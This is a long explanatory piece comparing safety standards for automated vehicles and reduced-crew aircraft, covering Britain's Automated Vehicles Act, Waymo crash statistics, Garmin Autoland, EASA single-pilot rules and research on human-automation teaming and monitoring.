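A machine that fails 1 per cent of the time and never recovers would fail far less often than the person does on the first attempt, but four times as often as the person does once recoveries are counted. The final rate is the one that matters to a passenger. However, the multiplication used to calculate the person's final rate assumes that whatever caused the mistake doesn't also make it harder to notice, which is optimistic for a tired pilot.

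### How Britain chose

The Law Commissions, which review British law, consulted on three possible safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never has an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents all wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

In the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Parliament chose the careful driver as the benchmark and added a second test. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for Britain's roads to be safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. The second test resembles the whole-crew standard, because a vehicle that drove well but caused other people to crash could fail it.

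In June 2026 the government published draft principles for public consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposed to require only that the vehicles match a careful and competent driver, arguing that nobody had defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits. It also proposed that any human data used for comparison should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

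The draft defines the "careful and competent" driver by behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, rather than by a crash rate. The government expects vehicles that behave this way to be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a list of behaviours leaves assessors plenty of room to disagree. According to the consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a much more demanding reading of the same words, under which the driver must be good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Few ordinary licence holders would qualify, so the Dutch standard may be closer to the best available driver.

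### The same machine passes and fails

The United Nations (2020) regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since January 2021, covers systems that take over driving within a lane. In situations that its detailed rules don't cover, such a system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human could. Engineers have had to turn that standard into numbers, and the regulation offers two simulated drivers to help assessors decide which crashes such a human could have prevented.

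One simulated driver uses fixed thresholds. When another car starts to cut in, it does nothing until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger.

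Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both simulated drivers on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the reconstruction and let each simulated driver respond instead. With no braking, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a collision.

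The fixed-threshold driver braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked, and it crashed three times. The fuzzy driver braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases and never crashed. It also braked too readily, once for a car still two lanes away.

Suppose an automated car went through the same 38 cases and crashed twice, both times in cases where the fixed-threshold driver also crashed. An assessor using the fixed-threshold driver would pass the car, concluding that a competent human couldn't have prevented either crash, but one using the fuzzy driver would fail it, concluding that a competent human could have prevented both. The car would also fail against the volunteers, since none of them crashed.

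The volunteers' perfect record is partly due to selection, because the researchers used only cases that had ended without a crash. But two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group's driving was probably average or somewhat worse. A careful driver ought to react sooner than they did, which makes the fixed-threshold driver look even less careful.

The same problem arises with the device that must detect when a lone pilot is incapacitated. One that takes 60 seconds would be faster than the 90-second average from the 1971 simulation but slower than the quickest crew member, who took 30, so its designer couldn't use "as good as a pilot" to decide whether it is finished.

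### Waymo's two human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with different human drivers for different purposes. To decide whether its software is ready, it compares the system's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model driver who is sober and always watches the developing conflict. Waymo calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

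Waymo compares its taxis with all local drivers in its public crash statistics. It calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It compares that rate with the crashes it must report to the American road-safety regulator, whoever was at fault. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, roughly 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

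The advantage varies a good deal by type of crash. These are some of its figures for crashes in which anyone was hurt:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |

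Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, still a large difference. The comparison can't adjust for time of day, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately. Its cars can also request help from a remote human in confusing situations, so the record reflects the combined performance of the cars and their human helpers.

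Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for local drivers. This doesn't directly show that the cars are safer than a careful driver, but a careful driver would need less than a fifth of the average crash rate to do better. The choice of human comparison matters most when a machine is only slightly better than average. Waymo also reports 92 per cent fewer injury insurance claims over 25 million miles than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models with better safety equipment.

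### Scoring an AI pilot

No automated crew member has a record like this, but test pilots have long scored aircraft in flight. They rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the aircraft is controllable. The answers lead to a score from 1, for excellent handling, to 10, for an aircraft that will go out of control during part of the task.

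Robert Joslin, a former FAA test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed a similar approach for AI in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). He would score every case in which a human has to step in because the automation did something wrong or failed to act. An intervention scores 1 or 2 if the flight could continue normally, 3 or 4 if it could continue safely but not by normal procedures, and 5 or 6 in an emergency. The lower score in each pair means an existing procedure was enough, and the higher score means the pilot had to adapt or invent one. Test pilots would use the results to judge whether the AI performed at least as well as a human pilot.

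Joslin's 2026 conference talk, *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, tries the scale on safety reports that pilots had submitted voluntarily, because he couldn't obtain confidential flight-test records. His search returned 139 reports, many of them irrelevant. The ones he kept scored from 1 to 5. He gave the automation a 1 when a pilot had to correct a speed of 270 knots where the limit was 250. In a case that scored 5, the guidance display showed the aircraft on course for landing, but it would have missed the runway if the pilot hadn't taken over.

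The trial shows that the scale can sort interventions by seriousness. It can't show whether a machine performs as well as a human copilot, because Joslin left out cases in which pilots corrected their own mistakes or a colleague's, and assessors would need those cases to work out how often a human copilot needs rescuing. Voluntary reports also don't show how many flights needed no intervention, so assessors can't calculate a rate from them. To compare a machine with a copilot, assessors would have to score both over the same flights and check that each intervention was justified, since a nervous captain could intervene unnecessarily and give a good machine a bad record.

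### Equal averages and rare emergencies

A machine can match a person's overall performance and still do much worse in emergencies. In a hypothetical example, a copilot and a machine each face 100,000 routine situations and 100 emergencies.

| | Copilot's errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 routine situations | 100 | 50 |
| 100 emergencies | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 110 |

The totals are equal, so a regulator who looked only at the bottom row would approve the machine, even though it errs six times as often in emergencies, where an error is most likely to kill.

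Defenders of parity can reply that the machine should match the human in each kind of situation. This machine would fail that test because it makes 60 errors in emergencies, where the limit would be 10. Joslin makes a version of this demand in Defense Acquisition Magazine, wanting AI to match a human in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and in unforeseen situations.

Unforeseen situations are the hardest to handle. Joslin argues that an AI couldn't have learned from events that had never happened before, and he gives two examples for which pilots had no procedure. One crew lost their engines at low altitude after hitting a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Another, at Sioux City, lost all hydraulic power and steered by varying engine thrust, and more than half of those on board survived.

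The crews in the Hudson and Sioux City emergencies improvised because they hadn't been trained for those situations. Assessors can test whether a machine improvises as well as people do by giving it and human crews the same unfamiliar simulated emergencies. They should compare the machine with how crews usually perform in these tests. People remember the Hudson and Sioux City because those crews did so well, and a typical crew might not have. Requiring the machine to match them would hold it to the standard of the best pilots available, or a higher one.

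Requiring parity with humans in every situation can also cause the kind of avoidable harm that parity's defenders set out to prevent. The more finely a regulator divides up emergencies, the more likely it is that a good machine will do worse than people in at least one of them. The regulator could then reject a machine that would save lives overall because it did worse in a single rare emergency.

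## The case for accepting less than human performance in some situations

To approve a life-saving machine that has one weak spot, a regulator has to accept that it will sometimes do worse than a person. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that a hospital may sometimes use an AI system that is less accurate than its clinicians, either because the system acts sooner or because it costs less and frees money for other patients.

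By accuracy they mean the share of yes-or-no judgements that are correct:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) ÷ all judgements.

A true positive is a sick patient whom the system identifies as sick, and a true negative is a healthy patient whom it clears. Mainz and colleagues make their argument about a difficult case, in which the AI decides alone, the disease is deadly, and the AI is compared with the best clinician reasonably available.

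### Less accurate but sooner

Their example of speed is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that kills roughly 30 per cent of the people who develop it. Each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8 per cent. A system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before the symptoms appear. Mainz and colleagues imagine clinicians and a faster AI each judging 100 patients:

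| | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Missed cases, all fatal | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths after a correct but late diagnosis | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

All 100 patients in the original example have sepsis, which leaves no room for false alarms, so the example works better if some of them are healthy. It also requires that delay be very harmful and that unnecessary treatment be acceptable compared with late treatment or none. Sepsis meets both conditions because antibiotics and intravenous fluids are safe for most individual patients, although overuse of antibiotics promotes resistance.

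This is less permissive than it sounds, because the AI is worse than the clinicians at sorting patients but better at keeping them alive. A hospital that judged performance by deaths would conclude that the AI had outperformed the clinicians, so a defender of the parity standard could approve it without abandoning that standard.

The same reasoning could apply to the device that monitors a lone pilot for signs of incapacity. Near the ground, a device that reacts within ten seconds might save more aircraft than a colleague who takes 90, even if it misses more cases. Whether its false alarms are tolerable depends on what it does when it raises one. If it wakes the resting pilot unnecessarily, that pilot loses some sleep, but if it takes the controls from a healthy pilot during a difficult manoeuvre, it could cause an accident.

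### When the saving is a salary

The argument from cost accepts worse results for some patients to save money. Mainz and colleagues cite a study of diabetic screening in Singapore, which found that replacing human practitioners with AI could save about $15 million a year by 2050. Because the screening would lose no accuracy, the study shows how large the savings might be, but not whether they would justify worse results.

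Mainz and colleagues limit the argument in several ways. A system no better than a coin toss is useless however cheap it is, and a duty of care may entitle patients to some minimum accuracy. The savings must also produce a net medical benefit. They doubt that relieving millions of headaches could justify losing even a few lives.

Savings may also benefit people other than those who bear the risk. Suppose a hospital adopts a cheaper, slightly less accurate test for stomach cancer and spends the savings on better treatment for broken ankles. Some cancer patients may die so that a larger number of people can walk a little better. A utilitarian could accept this if the total benefit were large enough, but many other philosophers would not. Mainz and colleagues leave the dispute open, but reply that their argument still works when a hospital accepts less accuracy for a mild disease to treat a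 severe one better.

An airline that replaces a pilot with a less safe machine gives up some safety to save money. According to Travel Tomorrow, EASA has named lower operating costs as one of the factors driving reduced-crew operations. As an invented example, suppose that a pilot costs $200 per flight hour, that the machine costs nothing, and that replacing the pilot causes one extra crash every 10 million flight hours, killing 200 people. Over those 10 million hours, the airline would save $2 billion, or $10 million for each person killed.

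A health service could probably save more than one life with $10 million, so the trade might pass Mainz and colleagues' test if the money went to a health service. An airline would more likely spend it on lower fares, wages or dividends. Lower fares could save some lives by getting people to fly instead of drive, but the one-pilot cruise is meant for long flights, and few of those passengers would otherwise have driven.

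A pilot shortage is a closer parallel to medicine. If an airline used pilots freed by automation to give tired crews more rest, it would be accepting a higher risk of a crash from automation in return for a lower risk from fatigue. Using them to open new routes would trade safety for money, which Europe's test of equivalent safety wouldn't allow.

### When the machine can't hand back control

The case for accepting poor performance is stronger when nobody else can do the job, which is why Alves and colleagues want a machine that will "never give up". Safety analyses of autopilots largely assume that the autopilot can safely disconnect and give the pilots control, but a lone pilot may be unconscious or fighting a cockpit fire.

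Air France 447 shows that the assumption can fail even with two pilots in their seats. BEA investigators found that when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled. The left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but the copilots never applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

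A machine that held pitch and thrust constant, as Alves and colleagues suggest, might even have done slightly better than a pilot following the same procedure, by using the last good airspeed readings and the aircraft's current speed over the ground. Such a machine is hard to certify because an aircraft at that height has little margin between flying so slowly that it stalls and flying so fast that it begins to shake.

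Their other example is United flight 232, the Sioux City accident of 1989. The US accident investigator's report, *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (NTSB, 1990), describes how debris from the tail engine destroyed all three hydraulic systems, leaving the flight controls useless. An off-duty training pilot came forward from first class and steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines, one in each hand. The aircraft reached the runway 44 minutes after the failure, at about 215 knots and sinking fast, and its right wingtip struck first. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. In *United 232* (1991), the captain calls the loss of all flight controls a "one-in-a-billion" event and says luck was part of the reason people survived.

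Alves and colleagues think software could steer an aircraft with its engines in the same way. If it saved half the aircraft that lost their controls, it would fail any ordinary certification test, but without the software or an exceptional crew, those aircraft would probably all crash.

They therefore propose relaxing certification requirements for these situations. Controllers would treat the aircraft as if a human pilot had declared an emergency, and the machine would abandon its planned route and try to land as soon as possible. They add two safeguards against abuse.

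Manufacturers must not use the relaxed requirements as a "get out" for difficult cases that still need strong certification. Alves and colleagues don't explain how to identify those cases, and their own examples may need different treatment. Pilots already had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, so the fault on Air France 447 was foreseeable. A regulator could reasonably insist on speed sensors that don't all ice up together before relaxing any requirements. The United crew had no procedure for losing all three hydraulic systems, which makes that accident a better candidate for relaxed requirements.

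The other safeguard is assurance that the machine won't enter its emergency mode when it shouldn't. Alves and colleagues want an independent monitor to compare the flight with a simple model of safe flying. One rule might require the landing gear to stay up when the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or faster than 250 knots, except in an emergency. If the flight breaks a rule, the monitor raises an alarm. A human pilot may override the alarm, but the machine has to correct the problem.

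Even a useful emergency mode can do more harm than good if it starts at the wrong time. Suppose aircraft lose all their controls once in a billion flight hours and the mode saves half of them. It then prevents one crash every 2 billion hours. If it also starts by mistake once in a million hours, and 1 in 100 of those mistakes ends in a crash, it causes one crash every 100 million hours, twenty times as many as it prevents. Loose requirements for how the mode flies in an emergency are therefore acceptable only if the requirements for deciding that there is an emergency are strict.

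### Landing with nobody at the controls

Emergency automatic landing is the clearest case for a lower standard, because the alternative is no pilot. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in May 2020, can land a small aircraft after its pilot collapses. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure, the aircraft becomes unstable or the pilot does nothing for too long. It then chooses an airport, broadcasts a mayday, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop.

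An examiner would fail a pilot who flew the way Autoland does. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, warns that the system can't detect other aircraft, doesn't respond to collision-avoidance commands and will land even if something is blocking the runway, and that some software versions may pick a closed runway. Franklin (2021) explains in *Emergency Autoland*, written for EASA, that the system also can't follow controllers' instructions. But without Autoland, Franklin writes, the aircraft could fly on uncontrolled until it ran out of fuel. If every such flight would otherwise crash, even a system that failed one time in ten would save nine aircraft in ten.

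Garmin used this reasoning to get its emergency landing system approved. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, told The Air Current that the safety case treated a flight with an incapacitated crew as "post-catastrophic". Regulators therefore accepted lower reliability than they require of the automatic landing systems on airliners, which have two or three copies of key equipment. Straub said that a one-in-a-billion requirement would have put the system out of reach for many small aircraft. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements they had relaxed, so outsiders can't judge whether they went too far.

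The low standard applies only to emergencies. A Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for routine automated landings would be "much tougher" to certify. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for every phase of normal flight. According to The Air Current, the company is designing it to meet or exceed the full safety requirements for small aeroplanes and the existing standards for automatic landing.

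Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. The system activated automatically, flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. However, AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. They had put on their oxygen masks and could have taken over. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator called their decision to leave the system engaged a "conservative judgment".

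The incident resembled the problem of inappropriate entry that Alves and colleagues had raised. Autoland responded to the cabin pressure as designed and announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio while two capable pilots sat at the controls. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although a pilot in command may break any rule as far as an emergency requires. The Air Current reports that the FAA was investigating, and that the manual doesn't state, for a supervising pilot, that the system can't abandon a landing and go around. Garmin had little reason to design for supervising pilots because the safety case assumed there wouldn't be any.

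By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, but the system still had only one recorded real-world activation, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One safe landing is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of landing safely on its first use.

On an aircraft that would have carried only one pilot anyway, it makes sense to accept a low standard from an automated system when the alternative is no pilot. Large passenger aircraft already carry another pilot who can take over. If an airline replaced that pilot with an emergency landing system, the system might be the only way to land after the remaining pilot collapsed, but only because of the airline's decision. A fair comparison would include the pilot it replaced.

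Suppose a pilot collapses once in a million flight hours, a second pilot then lands safely 999 times in 1,000, and a machine does so 95 times in 100. On an aircraft with one pilot, adding the machine cuts the rate of crashes after a collapse from one in a million hours to one in 20 million. On an airliner, replacing the second pilot with the same machine raises the rate from one in a billion hours to one in 20 million, a fiftyfold increase.

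## The case for judging the whole crew instead of each member

The emergency landing system in the last example landed safely 95 times in 100 on both aircraft, yet made one much safer and the other much more dangerous. Supporters of the whole-crew standard therefore argue against scoring the machine by itself. Passengers come to harm only from errors that nobody on board catches, so a regulator should compare how often errors go uncaught in the crew with the machine and in the crew it would replace.

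### A less accurate machine can be the better partner

Suppose a pilot misses 1 hazard in 100, and an airline can choose between two machines to check the pilot's work. Machine A misses 2 per cent of all hazards, but it also misses half of the ones the pilot misses. Machine B misses 10 per cent, and its misses have nothing to do with the pilot's. To find how many hazards get past both, multiply the pilot's miss rate by the share of those misses that the machine misses too:

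With Machine A: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

With Machine B: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Machine B misses five times as many hazards as Machine A, but a crew that includes it misses only a fifth as many.

Machine A's miss rate alone is a poor guide to how good a partner it will be. In 10,000 hazards it misses 200, which might include all 100 of the pilot's misses or none of them. Assessors have to test the pilot and the machine on the same hazards and count the ones that both miss. That number depends on how the machine works. If Machine A transcribes controllers' radio calls, it may misinterpret the same garbled transmissions as the pilot. Machine B might be a cruder device that doesn't use the radio and instead compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and the filed route.

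Neither machine would meet the parity standard if the second pilot also misses 1 hazard in 100. Whether they meet the whole-crew standard depends on how often two pilots miss the same hazard. If the pilots' misses are independent, only 1 hazard in 10,000 gets past both, and replacing one of them with Machine B makes the crew ten times worse. But pilots on the same flight hear the same radio and may be equally tired. If the second pilot misses a fifth of what the first one misses, 20 hazards in 10,000 get past them, and replacing one of them with Machine B halves that number. The two crews perform equally well if the second pilot misses a tenth of what the first one misses, so an airline would have to measure the overlap between its human pilots as well.

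False alarms complicate the choice. Suppose hazards arise once every 1,000 flight hours, Machine A raises a false alarm once every 10,000 hours, and Machine B raises one every 100 hours.

| Over 10 million flight hours | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by the machine | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed by both pilot and machine | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100,000 |
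| Share of warnings that are real | 91% | 8% |

With Machine B, the crew misses 40 fewer hazards than with Machine A but has 99,000 more false alarms, or about 2,500 for each miss avoided. Machine A would be the better choice if more than 1 in 2,500 of the extra false alarms led to something as bad as a missed hazard, such as a needless turn into another aircraft's path.

Machine B also does worse than Machine A if the pilot ignores too many of its warnings. Machine B warns of 90 of the 100 hazards that the pilot misses. A pilot who dismissed half of those warnings would let through 55 hazards, made up of the 45 dismissed and the 10 that Machine B misses. A pilot who heeded every warning from Machine A would let through 50.

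### Putting both kinds of error in one formula

Alves and colleagues combine missed dangers and false alarms in a formula for an aircraft with one pilot, an automated crew member and the independent monitor they propose. Monitors in today's aircraft each watch one function. A fuel-system monitor, for instance, checks that the fuel system does what its specification requires. Software that learns from data may have no such specification, and the pilot makes mistakes too, so Alves and colleagues want their monitor to watch the whole aircraft and its surroundings, whoever is flying. The risk per unit of time is then no more than

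c1 × (FA × PM1) + c2 × PM2

where:

- FA is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and automation, gets into a potentially unsafe condition.
- PM1 is the probability that the monitor fails to detect that condition.
- PM2 is the probability that the monitor signals danger when there is none.
- c1 is the cost of an undetected failure, and c2 is the cost of a false alarm.

An undetected failure could destroy the aircraft, so FA × PM1 has to be about one in a billion per hour. Alves and colleagues believe present aircraft achieve this partly because two pilots catch problems and partly because designers keep the automation conservative. Flying with one pilot and more ambitious automation weakens both protections, though the automation should prevent some of the pilot errors behind many of today's accidents. The monitor has to make up any remaining shortfall.

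Alves and colleagues set a target of 0.1 for PM1, the probability that the monitor misses a danger, and admit to "plucking" the number from the air. This target allows the pilot and automation to get into trouble ten times as often as a present-day aircraft does, since 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹. If they got into trouble a hundred times as often, the monitor could miss only 1 danger in 100. Alves and colleagues say that engineers could meet the target by being 90 per cent confident that the monitor is perfect, because even if an imperfect monitor missed every danger, the overall probability of a miss would be 0.1.

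Making the monitor warn sooner is an easy way to miss fewer dangers, but it produces more false alarms. Pilots may be able to override a false alarm, but if they get too many, they may ignore a real one. Alves and colleagues therefore treat false alarms as fairly serious and allow one per aircraft per year, which they convert to a PM2 of 0.0001. That conversion fits an aircraft that flies all 8,760 hours in a year. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would get a false alarm about every three years. Alves and colleagues call the two targets together "a demanding combination".

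Even at that rate, false alarms could account for most of the risk. With both targets met, the two halves of the formula are equal when a false alarm is one hundred-thousandth as harmful as a crash. So if more than 1 false alarm in 100,000 caused a crash, the monitor's false alarms would do more harm than the dangers it missed.

Multiplying FA by PM1 is valid only if the monitor's failures are independent of everyone else's, which is why Alves and colleagues want the monitor to be physically separate and differently designed. Otherwise, the monitor could turn out like Machine A. They also assume that a large aircraft can supply the monitor with all the data it needs. On Air France 447, however, ice blocked the speed sensors, and a separate monitor reading them would have received the same false speeds.

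The crew's safety also depends on who prevails when its members disagree. Alves and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has a seizure and kicks the rudder hard over. To save the aircraft, the machine must be able to take control and keep it. But if a disabled or malicious pilot can't override the machine, neither can a healthy pilot when the machine is at fault. Alves and colleagues argue that no design can protect against both dangers, so designers have to decide in advance who has final authority in each situation. Testing the pilot and the machine separately wouldn't reveal the risks of that choice.

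### How a machine changes the pilot beside it

So far the pilot has missed 1 hazard in 100 with either machine, but real people adjust to their partners. If a pilot who relied on Machine B began to miss 5 hazards in 100, the pair would miss 0.5 per cent of hazards, the same share as the original pilot with Machine A.

Psychologists call this kind of relaxation complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore seems to be partly a way of saving attention for other work, which would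 make it a greater risk for a lone pilot who has taken on a colleague's tasks.

An unreliable machine can be worse than none. Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of automated diagnostic aids in 2007 and found that an aid generally improved people's performance if it was right more than about 70 per cent of the time and worsened it if it was right less often. The aid's reliability mattered more when people were busy, probably because they relied on it to keep up with their other work.

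Seventy per cent is a poor pass mark for a cockpit, because no regulator would approve a crew member that was wrong three times in ten. The figure is an average across laboratory tasks in which the aids failed often enough for researchers to measure the effect, so it is of little use in predicting how a pilot would behave beside a machine that is wrong once in 10,000 flights. A machine's score also depends on the measure used. Machine B catches 90 per cent of hazards, but only 8 per cent of its warnings are real.

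*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the human and AI together did better than the human alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was the stronger partner and to hurt when the AI was. One plausible reason is that a person who is worse than the AI at a task is also bad at knowing when to overrule it. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing.

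This casts doubt on the idea that putting a pilot in charge of a very good machine will make it safer. But in most of the experiments the AI advised and the human decided, whereas cockpit crews divide the work and check each other. The meta-analysis also didn't compare a human and an AI with two humans, which is the comparison a regulator needs before removing a pilot. And the experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's.

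The poor results may be partly due to how researchers ran the experiments. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in 2025 and found that combinations did relatively better when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. In most of the experiments, researchers didn't give participants this feedback. Airlines could give it to pilots in simulators, where instructors know which warnings were false. On an ordinary flight, a pilot who follows a machine's advice may never find out whether it was needed.

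### Europe's test of equivalence

EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* set out the agency's plan for writing the rules on cruise flight with one pilot, which it calls eMCO. Europe's whole-crew standard for these operations comes from that plan, which called for "an equivalent or higher level of safety".

The test applies to the whole operation, and the automated crew member is only one part of it. EASA also wanted airlines to screen and support pilots' mental health, manage their fatigue, plan routes in more detail and run a better-equipped control centre on the ground. This gives an airline several ways to reach the same level of safety. For example, if a machine is slow to detect that a pilot is drowsy, the airline might compensate with shorter shifts.

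Such arrangements protect passengers only if operators follow them. In September 2026, the FAA ended single-pilot flying on some Citation jets by withdrawing a 40-year-old exemption that affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). An operation that is safe as designed may therefore become less safe after years of use, even if the equipment works as well as ever.

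To find out whether the one-pilot cruise could meet the European test, Rutten and colleagues described how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one of them were asleep. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed pilots across Europe. They also tested crews in simulators, using an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and the grogginess that follows sleep, and an A350 simulator to study normal flying and equipment failures.

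Fatigue was the most striking result. In the A320 trials, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep, although the workload never rose above a comfortable, busy pace. Pilots alone at the controls also reported being bored throughout. In the A350 trials, a complex failure could instead give the lone pilot a very high workload, though this varied a lot between crews.

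More encouragingly, crews who had just cut short a one-pilot period dealt with an engine fire as well as crews who hadn't. But the fire broke out up to three minutes after the resting pilot had woken and returned to the cockpit, so the trial didn't test how a pilot would cope with a fire alone. Few crews took part, and they said it was hard to start working as a team again.

Other difficulties had little to do with the machine's accuracy. EASA wanted crews to be able to return to two-pilot flying at any time unless a pilot was incapacitated, but a pilot who has just woken may not be fit to help. Most participants in the A350 trials struggled to follow a rule that barred a newly woken pilot from working for a fixed recovery period. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have 15 seconds to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask. The pilot on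 duty must also stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, so some would have to leave the controls before their colleague was fit to take over.

Rutten and colleagues also considered ways to detect a pilot's incapacity without a second pilot watching. No single instrument could detect every form of incapacity. Software that checks for illogical inputs is of little use during a long cruise, when the pilot has no reason to touch the controls. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might miss subtle confusion, and some cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

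The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety, which is a weaker claim than saying that the one-pilot cruise would be more dangerous. Their conclusion partly reflects missing information, because manufacturers hadn't given them details of the systems they were developing. They also compared safety situation by situation, and based their conclusion on finding some situations in which nobody could show equivalence. EASA's goal, however, was an equivalent *overall* level of safety. On that reading, an airline could offset extra risk in one situation with less risk in another.

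Rest is the most obvious candidate for such an offset. Two pilots who have slept properly during the cruise might land the aircraft more safely than two who have stayed up together. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so today's crews don't always have two alert pilots there either. Rutten and colleagues couldn't say whether longer rest periods would leave pilots less tired overall. The pilots' association ECA objects that the real purpose of the extra rest is to raise the limit on how long crews may fly. If airlines used it that way, they would lose the safety gain that was supposed to offset the risk of leaving one pilot alone during the cruise. Rutten and colleagues assumed that the limits on flying hours would stay the same.

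Europe's plans have since stalled. In January 2025 EASA moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). The same update included plans for rules on the "smart cockpit", EASA's term for equipment that lightens the crew's workload and monitors their alertness. By the time of its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), EASA had dropped smaller crews from the rulemaking task's title, renamed the task after smart cockpits, and put it on hold.

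EASA is still developing its rules on AI. The public had until March 2026 to comment on the first proposal, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. Europe may therefore approve AI as a cockpit assistant well before it decides whether the same AI could replace a pilot. That order would help the whole-crew standard, because airlines could record how often the machine and the pilots miss the same things while a second pilot is still there to catch them.

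### A weak machine behind an overworked pilot

Critics of the whole-crew standard worry that a good result for the crew can hide a bad crew member. For example, one machine might make ten serious errors every 1,000 hours, often enough that the pilot stays alert and catches 99 in 100. A better machine might make only one every 1,000 hours, but its pilot is less watchful and catches 90 in 100. Both crews let through one error every 10,000 hours, so they are equally safe by this measure.

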